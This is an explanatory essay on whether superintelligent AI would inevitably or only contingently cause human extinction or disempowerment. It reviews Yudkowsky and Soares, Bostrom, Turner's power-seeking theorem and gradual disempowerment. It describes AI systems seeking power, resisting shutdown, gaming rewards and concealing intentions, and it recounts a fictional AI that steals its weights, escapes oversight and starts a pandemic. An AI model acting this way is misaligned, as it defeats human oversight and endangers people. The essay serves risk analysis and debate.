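# Whether advanced AI could displace or end humanity, and whether that is inevitable or contingent

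## What it means for an AI catastrophe to be inevitable or contingent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers think superintelligence would kill humanity or push it aside. Others think such a disaster, if it happened at all, would result from an accident or a choice that could have gone otherwise. Much of the argument depends on what "inevitable" means. People use it to mean that someone is certain to build the technology, that disaster is certain to follow if someone does, or both.

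### Which catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans. Displacement means that humans are no longer the ones who run the economy and decide the future, whether or not they die. Disempowerment, the political side of displacement, means that humans permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them. Existential catastrophe covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A disaster that kills many people is none of these if the survivors recover and continue to run their own affairs.

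Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a collapse of civilization from which survivors could never rebuild each need a separate argument. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody stopped the process and why no group of people anywhere survived. Humans live across the planet in very different circumstances, so some could survive even an unprecedented global disaster. Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster. People could hand decisions to AI systems one by one, and the loss of control would become permanent only when they had no realistic way to take those decisions back.

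Lists of arguments about AI risk often group human extinction with a drastic loss of human influence. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* puts both under one heading, which is reasonable for someone who regards both as the loss of the future. But one argument on that list is that AI systems will become more competent than people, so people will let them make most decisions and will therefore lose control. That argument would need further premises to show that humanity would go extinct.

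### How the idea developed

The worry that machines will displace humans predates computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors and that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time". He expected machines to rule humans as humans rule horses and dogs, but not to kill them. People would probably live in some comfort, since the machines would need them for feeding and repairs. Yet he also urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they could not, their servitude had already begun. It is unclear how seriously he meant this. In 1872 he told Charles Darwin that a later chapter on machines, in his novel *Erewhon*, only showed how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. The mathematician Alan Turing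 applied the idea to computers in 1951. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, proposed a mechanism in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all such work could design a still better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion"; the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

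Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity* and that turned out wrong. He also attached a condition that later writers tended to drop, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known book on this worry. As Betz (2017) reconstructs its thesis in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an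 intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. A default can be changed, and Bostrom asks how people might arrange the starting conditions so as to survive. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Signatories did not have to estimate the risk or say whether it could be avoided.

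### How far AI has come

AI systems now do some intellectual work at or beyond the level of leading experts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists several signs of this. OpenAI's model o3 matched the score of the 175th best of 150,000 contestants in competitive programming, and another OpenAI model later took second place at the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, a programming contest. The research group METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling about every seven months. New leading models come out every few months, so these results from 2025 understate what AI can do in December 2026. Current systems are not superintelligent, but they are much closer to it than any that existed when Good and Bostrom wrote. Sienicki and Sienicki wrote in October 2026 that many scenarios of catastrophe depend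 on abilities that AI has not yet shown, or on conditions that may never arise.

### Two questions in one

Facts like these bear on whether anyone will build superintelligence. They tell much less about what would happen afterwards. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, complain that public debate jumps to the harm or benefit of AGI and skips the prior question of whether AGI will transform society at all. The two questions fit into one line:

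P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

The chance that superintelligence ends or displaces humanity is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose Anna puts these chances at 90% and 10%, while Ben puts them at 10% and 90%. Both get a total of 9%, but Anna should fund safety research and Ben should fund efforts to stop construction. For Anna, cutting the chance of building by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.1 points, while cutting the chance of catastrophe after building by one point lowers it by 0.9. For Ben, these figures are reversed.

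The formula leaves out catastrophes that need no superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that more limited systems could already be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. A complete version would add the chance that nobody builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance of an AI catastrophe in that case. P(catastrophe if built) can also change, because it is an average over who builds the system, when, and by what methods. A ten-year delay might lower this probability without changing the chance that superintelligence is eventually built, if researchers used the time to make progress on alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend.

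The split does seem to match where experts disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The disagreements came mostly from forecasts and from beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and about three quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Even so, the finding is useful because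 evidence can change people's forecasts.

Amadori and colleagues found a similar pattern in written statements. Experts who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world and experts who expect extinction largely agree about how quickly AI will advance, but disagree about whether the builders could keep control of it. A third group expects AI to replace much human labor without overturning civilization, and disagrees with both about how transformative the technology will be.

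### Kinds of inevitability

An outcome is conditionally inevitable if it is bound to follow once some earlier step has happened. An ice cube left on a warm counter will melt, but nobody has to leave it there. An outcome is unconditionally inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone chooses, as the sun will set this evening. It is contingent if it depends on events or choices that could realistically have gone otherwise. For example, two cars might collide at a crossing but would have missed each other if one driver had stopped to look for her keys.

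Conditional inevitability means that P(catastrophe if built) is close to one. Unconditional inevitability means that both probabilities in the formula are close to one and stay there whatever people do. So someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and still consider it entirely contingent, because she expects governments to choose badly when they could choose well. Good went further in his 1998 note, since he thought competition had taken the choice away.

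Politicians and executives mostly use "inevitable" to describe the building of advanced AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often treated the development of AI as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same view in two essays that present AGI as the next stage of human history, though it could equally be described as the result of recent investment decisions. Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong version of this belief, in which a transformation by AI is certain, from a weak one, in which it is merely likely. They argue that the belief reinforces itself because those who hold it feel pressure to build advanced AI first. If they are right, P(built) depends partly on what people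 believe P(built) to be, which would be odd if the building of advanced AI were inevitable.

### Robust and fragile outcomes

An outcome is robust if many paths lead to it and fragile if changing one event would avert it. In *Nature and history*, Bouterse (2016) uses the same contrast for the history of science. Where possible histories converge, different beginnings end in nearly the same place; where they diverge, a small early difference grows into a large one. Whether an outcome is robust is a separate question from whether the universe is deterministic. Even if physics fixed every event of 28 June 1914, historians can still ask whether the First World War would have come if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had lived, because an attempt on his life that day is compatible with his survival. If war also comes in most of the nearby histories where he lives, the war was robust. In *Historical contingency*,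 Ben-Menahem (1997) treats contingency as a matter of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to its starting conditions, the more contingent it is.

How much a single safeguard reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on whether the catastrophe requires a series of steps or could happen by any of several routes. If it requires five steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, the total chance is about 33%, and blocking any one step reduces it to zero. If there are instead five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 67%, and closing one route only reduces it to 59%. These figures are invented, and real routes would share causes, so one good safeguard might close several routes and one bad failure might open several. Much of the dispute over AI is about which of these two pictures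 is right. Small risks that recur every year can also make an outcome robust, because they add up.

The robustness of an outcome depends on how broadly one describes it. "Some country builds superintelligence this century" would remain true under many changes to history that would make "an American company builds it in 2029" false. Robustness also changes with time. Bouterse observes that, if the history of science is contingent, the science of 2065 was much more settled in 2015 than in 1915, because by then scientists had passed many of the points where it could have developed differently. An AI catastrophe could likewise be avoidable in 2026 and unavoidable some years later.

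### Five positions

Five positions recur in the debate, and "inevitable" means something different in nearly every one:

- Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, on one view, so extinction is conditionally inevitable and the only safe choice is to leave it unbuilt.
- Others expect competition between companies and between states to displace humans without any attack by a machine, and they regard this as the likely course of events unless people coordinate to stop it.
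- Technological determinists, who believe that technology develops by its own logic and that human choices change its course little, hold that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses, and treat the question of whether it will be a catastrophe as a separate one.
- A more skeptical camp sees AI as a technology that people can keep under control, and so puts the chance of catastrophe low even if AI becomes very capable.
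- Finally, some hold that neither P(built) nor P(catastrophe if built) is close to zero or one, and that decisions people have yet to make will move both.

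## The view that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. The book is the best-known case that extinction is inevitable under that condition. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is worded slightly more cautiously, calling extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like the field's present methods or understanding.

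The argument is that companies grow AI systems by training and do not understand what they have grown. Training gives these systems goals that nobody chose. A capable system with almost any goal would want resources and would not want people to stop it. People would lose the resulting conflict and would not get a second try.

### Grown by training

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A training program then shows the model an example, adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely, and repeats this billions of times. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but no knowledge of photosynthesis. Engineers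 write payroll software line by line and can work out what any line does. Training also produces a model that works, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell how the model will behave, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare.

Engineers therefore cannot write a goal directly into the system's code. They can only reward behavior and see what results. Yudkowsky and Soares think the system will develop goals anyway, because training it to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to keep working toward success. They use "want" to describe how a system behaves, whether or not it feels anything. In this sense, the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it guards its queen, sets traps and wins games.

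Not everyone accepts that advanced AI must have goals even in this sense. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, cites Eric Drexler's view that people can and should build advanced systems without such goals. That may be possible, but companies are already building agents that carry out long tasks on their own, because such agents are useful and customers will pay for them.

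### Why the goals would come out wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with human evolution. Natural selection favored organisms that survived and reproduced, but it did not produce organisms that care about spreading their genes. Early humans who liked sweet things ate more energy-rich food and left more children, so their descendants inherited a taste for sugar. Once people knew enough chemistry, they made sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies this taste but supplies no energy. Someone who knew only the rules of natural selection would hardly have predicted sucralose, or the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch.

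In the comparison, training corresponds to natural selection, the behavior a company rewards to reproduction, and the model's eventual goals to the sweet tooth. A model whose goal is users' welfare and a model whose goal is something that merely accompanies users' approval would behave alike in training, so training would reward both. Their behavior would differ once they had more power over their surroundings, just as people could satisfy a sweet tooth without sugar once they had chemistry. An AI that sought expressions of happiness might drug people to get them. Or it might pursue something stranger, as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a tiny share of the goals training could produce would be good for people in all circumstances, and that training is very unlikely to produce one of them by luck.

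Researchers have seen small versions of this problem. Bales and colleagues describe a system that its designers rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It steered in circles to collect points and never finished the race, because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, the reward was fine, but the system still learned the wrong lesson. It had to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields in places with no monsters, where they were useless. This is much like the sweet tooth, though the harm was trivial compared with human extinction.

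### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a very intelligent system would not necessarily recognize that killing everyone is wrong. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding plans that achieve one's ends, and that skill does not determine what the ends are, just as a chemist's skill can be used to make medicines or poisons.

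The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense. But they argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals, and that such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence and might drop a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible.

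The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for optimism, but it does not make a murderous goal likely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that the danger depends on the goals future systems will actually have, which their designers' intentions and their training will constrain. The case for pessimism therefore has to rest on the claim about training.

### Why almost any goal would lead to power

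Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Money, computing power and knowledge help with most projects, and an agent that is switched off cannot finish any of them. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire assistants or buy more computers, and it would prove fewer theorems if its owners shut it down. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove a single theorem.

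The thesis has exceptions. For example, a system whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money. The usual list of shared means may also be too long. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Dmitri Gallow finds the case good for some items and poor for others. The argument for extinction depends on only two of these means, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

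On this view, a superintelligence could kill everyone without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of orangutans. Few people dislike orangutans and most would prefer to see them thrive, but people destroy their forests anyway because they want the land.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into mathematics. They describe a world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is a measure of how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

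POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can collect from state s onward. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to permanent shutdown. The right path leads to a room with two doors, and the agent will stay forever behind whichever door it picks. Each of the three endings has a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while the room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. An agent that cares only about the long run should go left only if shutdown has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three.

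The result does not depend on drawing the rewards evenly. Any three different rewards, say 1, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and shutdown gets the 9 in only two of them. With a thousand doors in the room and random rewards, shutdown would be best one time in 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for worlds with the right kind of symmetry. In the video game *Pac-Man*, one of their examples, death leads to a single "game over" screen while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favor staying alive.

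Turner and colleagues concede, however, that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to such policies but have not proved it. Their count also gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately and could reward a system for accepting shutdown. An agent that keeps its own options open does not necessarily take away anyone else's, and the paper does not establish when seeking power would disempower others.

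The optimal move also doesn't always lead to the state with more power. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour. The theorem is a good answer to the objection that expecting machines to seek power rests only on a confused analogy with human ambition, but it is much weaker evidence about what a particular trained model will do.

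### Why people would lose

MIRI expects AI to pass quickly through the human level. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can add computing power to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain, which has to fit through the birth canal. An AI can also copy itself in minutes, while a human takes about twenty years to grow to adulthood. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that even a large group of AIs at the level of a moderately gifted human genius could defeat humanity.

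They do not claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone. A person who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves, and they think the outcome of a conflict with superintelligence is similarly easy to predict. They illustrate this with a story about a fictional AI named Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, runs itself where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself, builds microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

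The power plants matter to the argument because a species can lose a conflict and still survive, as many animals defeated by humans have. In the story, people die out because the AI uses the whole planet and has no reason to leave room for them.

### Only one try

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure with superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. They compare the problem to engineering space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. A probe's defects often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can accelerate faster than operators can respond. A computer's defenses have to withstand an intelligent opponent looking for a flaw the designers missed, and with superintelligence that opponent could be the system itself.

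They argue that tests on weaker systems would not solve this, because people can safely test only an AI that could not kill them if it failed. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI compares this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general's good behavior while he is weak is little evidence of what he will do once he could win. At some point he will have enough soldiers, and the ruler's methods for keeping him loyal will have to work the first time.

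### What the "if" in the title means

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the word "if" deliberately. They expect someone to build superintelligence eventually, since companies want to and no law of physics forbids it, but they think governments can stop it. They cite the Cold War and ozone depletion as dangers that humanity handled. In the formula P(built) × P(catastrophe if built), they put the second factor close to one and want governments to push the first toward zero.

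They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. The book suggests that monitoring might apply to any group of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Bensinger writes that MIRI treats self-driving cars and AI for specific medical research as separate issues. Better methods could also prevent this outcome in principle, because the claim is about superintelligence built with something like today's knowledge. Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded more fatalistic. In a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he called survival "unattainable" and presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

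### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Kraus argues that the case depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Much of the dispute about alignment concerns the comparison between AI training and evolution. Kraus notes that nobody supervised natural selection, whereas engineers can pause training, check its progress, add test cases and make changes.

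The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar objection in a review posted on X. Developers can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, and can shape its behavior in much finer detail than evolution could. They can also partly see what is going on inside it, and can train it away from wanting power, a desire that evolution often rewarded. Dog breeding may be a closer parallel, since breeders select for temperament on purpose and most dogs are friendly, though no breeder has had to produce an animal more intelligent than the breeder.

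Bensinger agrees that developers have tools evolution lacked but doubts they are enough. He restates the argument without evolution, arguing that training for success produces a jumble of internal drives that happen to balance out to good performance in training. Current models already show signs of this, he says, and companies patch the symptoms because they rarely understand the causes. In his example, researchers painstakingly train a model to behave, but the training fails when users switch to Portuguese.

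This version is better than the analogy alone because researchers can check it against real models, but it still does not show that human extinction is nearly certain. Today's patches are shallow, which is a good reason to distrust them, but researchers may still find something deeper in the time they have.

### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

MacAskill also distinguishes imperfect from catastrophic misalignment. Current AI systems often do things their users did not want, but that is some way from trying to seize power. Similarly, an employee who pads her expenses is imperfectly aligned with her company, but her employer need not fear that she will try to destroy it.

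Bensinger replies that the issue is whether an AI's goals hold up in situations nobody trained it for, not whether they are perfect. A more capable AI discovers options it did not have before, and drives that coincide with good behavior in a chatbot might favor something terrible in a system that can remake the world. On this view, MacAskill's evidence comes from systems that have not yet had such options.

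MacAskill thinks that even a misaligned superintelligence might be safe if it disliked risk, because it might prefer a secure income to a gamble on taking over. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he proposed training AI systems to be very risk averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that would let people make credible contracts with them. Bensinger answers that seizing control is sometimes the safer option for an AI, because people left in charge might build a rival. An AI would also have little reason to keep a promise once it could take over without fear of failure. If he is right, such deals would work only while the AI was unsure it could take over, though people could still use that time to get help with alignment.

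### Gradual progress and the point of no return

MacAskill thinks the book neglects this intermediate period. He asks whether people today could align a system slightly below AGI, use it to help align AGI, and continue upward from there, rather than whether they could align a superintelligence directly. He expects AI to speed up AI research greatly, but less than in the most dramatic forecasts, so there would be some time to use each generation to help align the next.

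Clara Collier shares the objection. Her review, *More Was Possible*, says the book only partly explains some of its premises. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review, she argues that the case depends on a sudden jump in ability, even though Yudkowsky and Soares think it does not. Sable gains a new ability and a new desire to escape more or less overnight. Some people expect such a jump because human abilities grew explosively once people could learn within a lifetime and pass on what they learned, far faster than evolution could change their genes. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that this happened for reasons specific to evolution and is a poor guide to AI.

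Bensinger replies that the argument doesn't need the jump. He says progress in Sable's story is fairly gradual, and he compares slow and fast progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff and a 2,000-foot one. In his example, a general who gains only one soldier a day can still eventually stage a coup.

The example shows that gradual growth can cross a dangerous threshold, but it works mainly because the general may be hiding his intentions. If the ruler could read the general's mind, or if the general were loyal and changed little from day to day, the ruler could learn a good deal from yesterday's tests about how the general would act today. So the dispute depends less on whether progress is smooth than on whether researchers can detect deception before AI reaches the threshold, and whether they will know where the threshold is.

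Whether AI can help with alignment research also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. Bensinger expects weaker systems to get stuck, lead researchers nowhere, or be confidently wrong, and thinks stronger ones might work against the researchers. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough to use. In mathematics, people can often check an answer they could not have found. Alignment proposals are harder to check because there is no agreed test for success, but the claim that people could never recognize progress seems too strong.

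MacAskill and Bensinger agree that present alignment work is relevant but disagree about whether it could be sufficient. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it will fall short, even with help from AI and extra time. One commenter on the exchange asked why anyone should be confident that it will be enough. Both questions are fair and need answers, MacAskill's from anyone who says that everyone will die and the commenter's from anyone who wants to build superintelligence.

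### Whether a misaligned system would win

Intelligence is not the same as power, and Kraus points to several places in the story of Sable where people could have stopped the AI. Better security might have kept Sable from stealing its own weights, and stricter laboratory controls might have prevented the pandemic. Cheaper AI models could check a powerful system's outputs and memory for signs of a plot. Billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, and some might side with people. Even a superintelligence might need slow experiments before it could build microscopic factories.

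Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to align those other agents either, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. They also think a superintelligence would need fewer experiments because it would get more out of existing data and simulations. Their comparison with Stockfish is weaker than it seems, because chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board, while a new AI would start with no army and its opponents would control its electricity. Even a much stronger chess player can lose after giving up enough pieces at the start. The size of the AI's handicap would depend on what people connect it to, and Bensinger observes that after years of debate about whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer, companies connected their systems to the internet.

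The rest of the world would also change before superintelligence arrived. In the book, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus finds this implausible because job losses, scams and other visible disruptions could easily come first and might alarm the public. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is not good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus thinks would take another book to assess.

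### Whether the conclusion survives without the arguments

*The statement "IABIED" is true* (Kendiukhov, 2025) separates three claims that critics often conflate: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should halt development. Kendiukhov finds the arguments valid but thinks the title would be true even if more than 95% of them failed. He argues that people would have to solve many different, hard and independent problems under severe time pressure, and that failing at any of them could be fatal. On this view, solving only one of the problems does little good.

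A bad argument can have a true conclusion, but this picture assumes that the problems are independent and that each failure would be fatal, and both assumptions are disputed. One advance in reading the goals of AI systems might solve several problems at once. Critics who refuted nearly all of the book's arguments would probably also have refuted some of the reasons for thinking the problems are so hard. Collier's complaint applies here too, because the title is true only if present techniques will fail, and many of the arguments show only that they might.

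Kendiukhov's argument about the halt is stronger. A halt does not require certainty, since even a modest chance of extinction could justify extraordinary precautions. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book as the best general explanation of misalignment risk, even though its author is not persuaded of the book's thesis and dislikes its recommendations.

MacAskill objects to a halt partly on practical grounds. He thinks a global ban is extremely unlikely, and that if only the leading companies stopped, others would catch up and the race might resume with more competitors. Bensinger replies that calling a proposal unlikely can make it unlikely. MacAskill wants governments to monitor computing power and to have the option of slowing AI down later, but for now he leans slightly toward faster development, because he thinks it would spread the most dangerous period over a longer time and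 give society an earlier warning.

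## The view that competition would displace humans without any attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could displace people without the conflict that a machine wins in MIRI's argument. Companies, governments and individuals would keep choosing AI over people because it did a job better or more cheaply. Each choice might be sensible, and each AI system might do what its user asked, but together the choices could leave people unable to influence the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. They believe people can still prevent it, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

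Others had described parts of this before. As Kulveit and colleagues recount, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because it is faster, until none of them needs human workers or customers. In 2024 Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or war, and thought the last people would most likely die in the 2040s.

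### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that civilization suits people mostly because people are useful to it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labor, a share that has barely moved in a century. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by getting it to her, and she can afford it because someone pays her to work. If AI did all this work more cheaply, including hers, her wages would stop, and businesses would have less reason to make what she wants. Earlier machines left people other work. Calculators did the arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to calculate, and AI may take over that decision too.

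Governments have also depended on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and a ruler who treats citizens badly enough risks soldiers refusing to obey. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, AI systems ran the offices, and surveillance and autonomous weapons replaced most police and soldiers, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws too complicated for voters or the politicians themselves to follow.

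The dependence is less obvious in culture. Ideas used to spread only through people, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An idea that AI systems write, recommend and pass on to other AI systems has no such limit. A small precedent dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in other companies' models.

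Suppose a government responds to the loss of wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the burden onto the state, which is itself coming to need people less. The AI companies can also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax.

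A firm that insists on human oversight may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. The expectation of automation also encourages it, because students avoid trades they think AI will take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and a stronger reason to automate.

### An illustration with growth rates

A small lead in growth can transform an economy within a lifetime. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI-run firms hold 1% of all capital and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. The odds, meaning AI-run capital divided by all other capital, start at 1 to 99 and rise by a factor of 1.20/1.03 each year:

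odds after t years = (1/99) × (1.20/1.03)^t

If AI-run firms start with 1% of all capital and their capital grows 20% a year while the rest grows 3%, they will hold half of it after about 30 years (ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.03)). Their share is still only 18% after 20 years, so people might think they had plenty of time, but it reaches 82% after 40. The other capital grows to 2.4 times its original size in the first 30 years, so nobody need feel poor as their share shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy around them is rich.

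However, the calculation tracks who runs the capital, and people could still own all of it. This is the main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. Competition may push an owner to let AI run her business without oversight, but it gives her no reason to give the business away. If people own every AI-run firm in the illustration, they still own everything after 30 years, though a small group may own nearly all of it.

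Taxes could also change the result. Suppose a government takes half of the AI-run firms' profits and the firms keep the rest. They then grow by 10% a year and need about 70 years to reach half of all capital. If people receive the tax money and save it, the firms' share instead levels off at about 41%, because by then the yearly payments are large enough for people's capital to grow by 10% a year too.

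The growth rates would not stay fixed for decades either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) expects physical capital to replace human thinking as the bottleneck on growth once AI can do the thinking. The paper also considers an economy in which AI systems own part of the capital and people own the rest. People might do reasonably well in it, provided the AI systems respect their property.

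The law could forbid AI systems to own anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AI systems would run and people would own, and answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people would still vote and regulate AI. But in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first. In *48* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Guive Assadi argues for giving AI systems property rights so that they come to rely on the same property system as people. Robbing or killing people would then undermine something the AI systems value, and those that expect to become obsolete might fear the precedent. This would protect people only if AI systems could not agree to exclude humans from the system's protection.

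Defenders of the 2025 paper reply that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has no real say in how the government spends it. British kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, however, so that loss did not go unnoticed. Owners can also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. And people who live entirely on investments need a state that will protect those investments, because they can't earn back what they lose as a worker could.

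### Horses and comparative advantage

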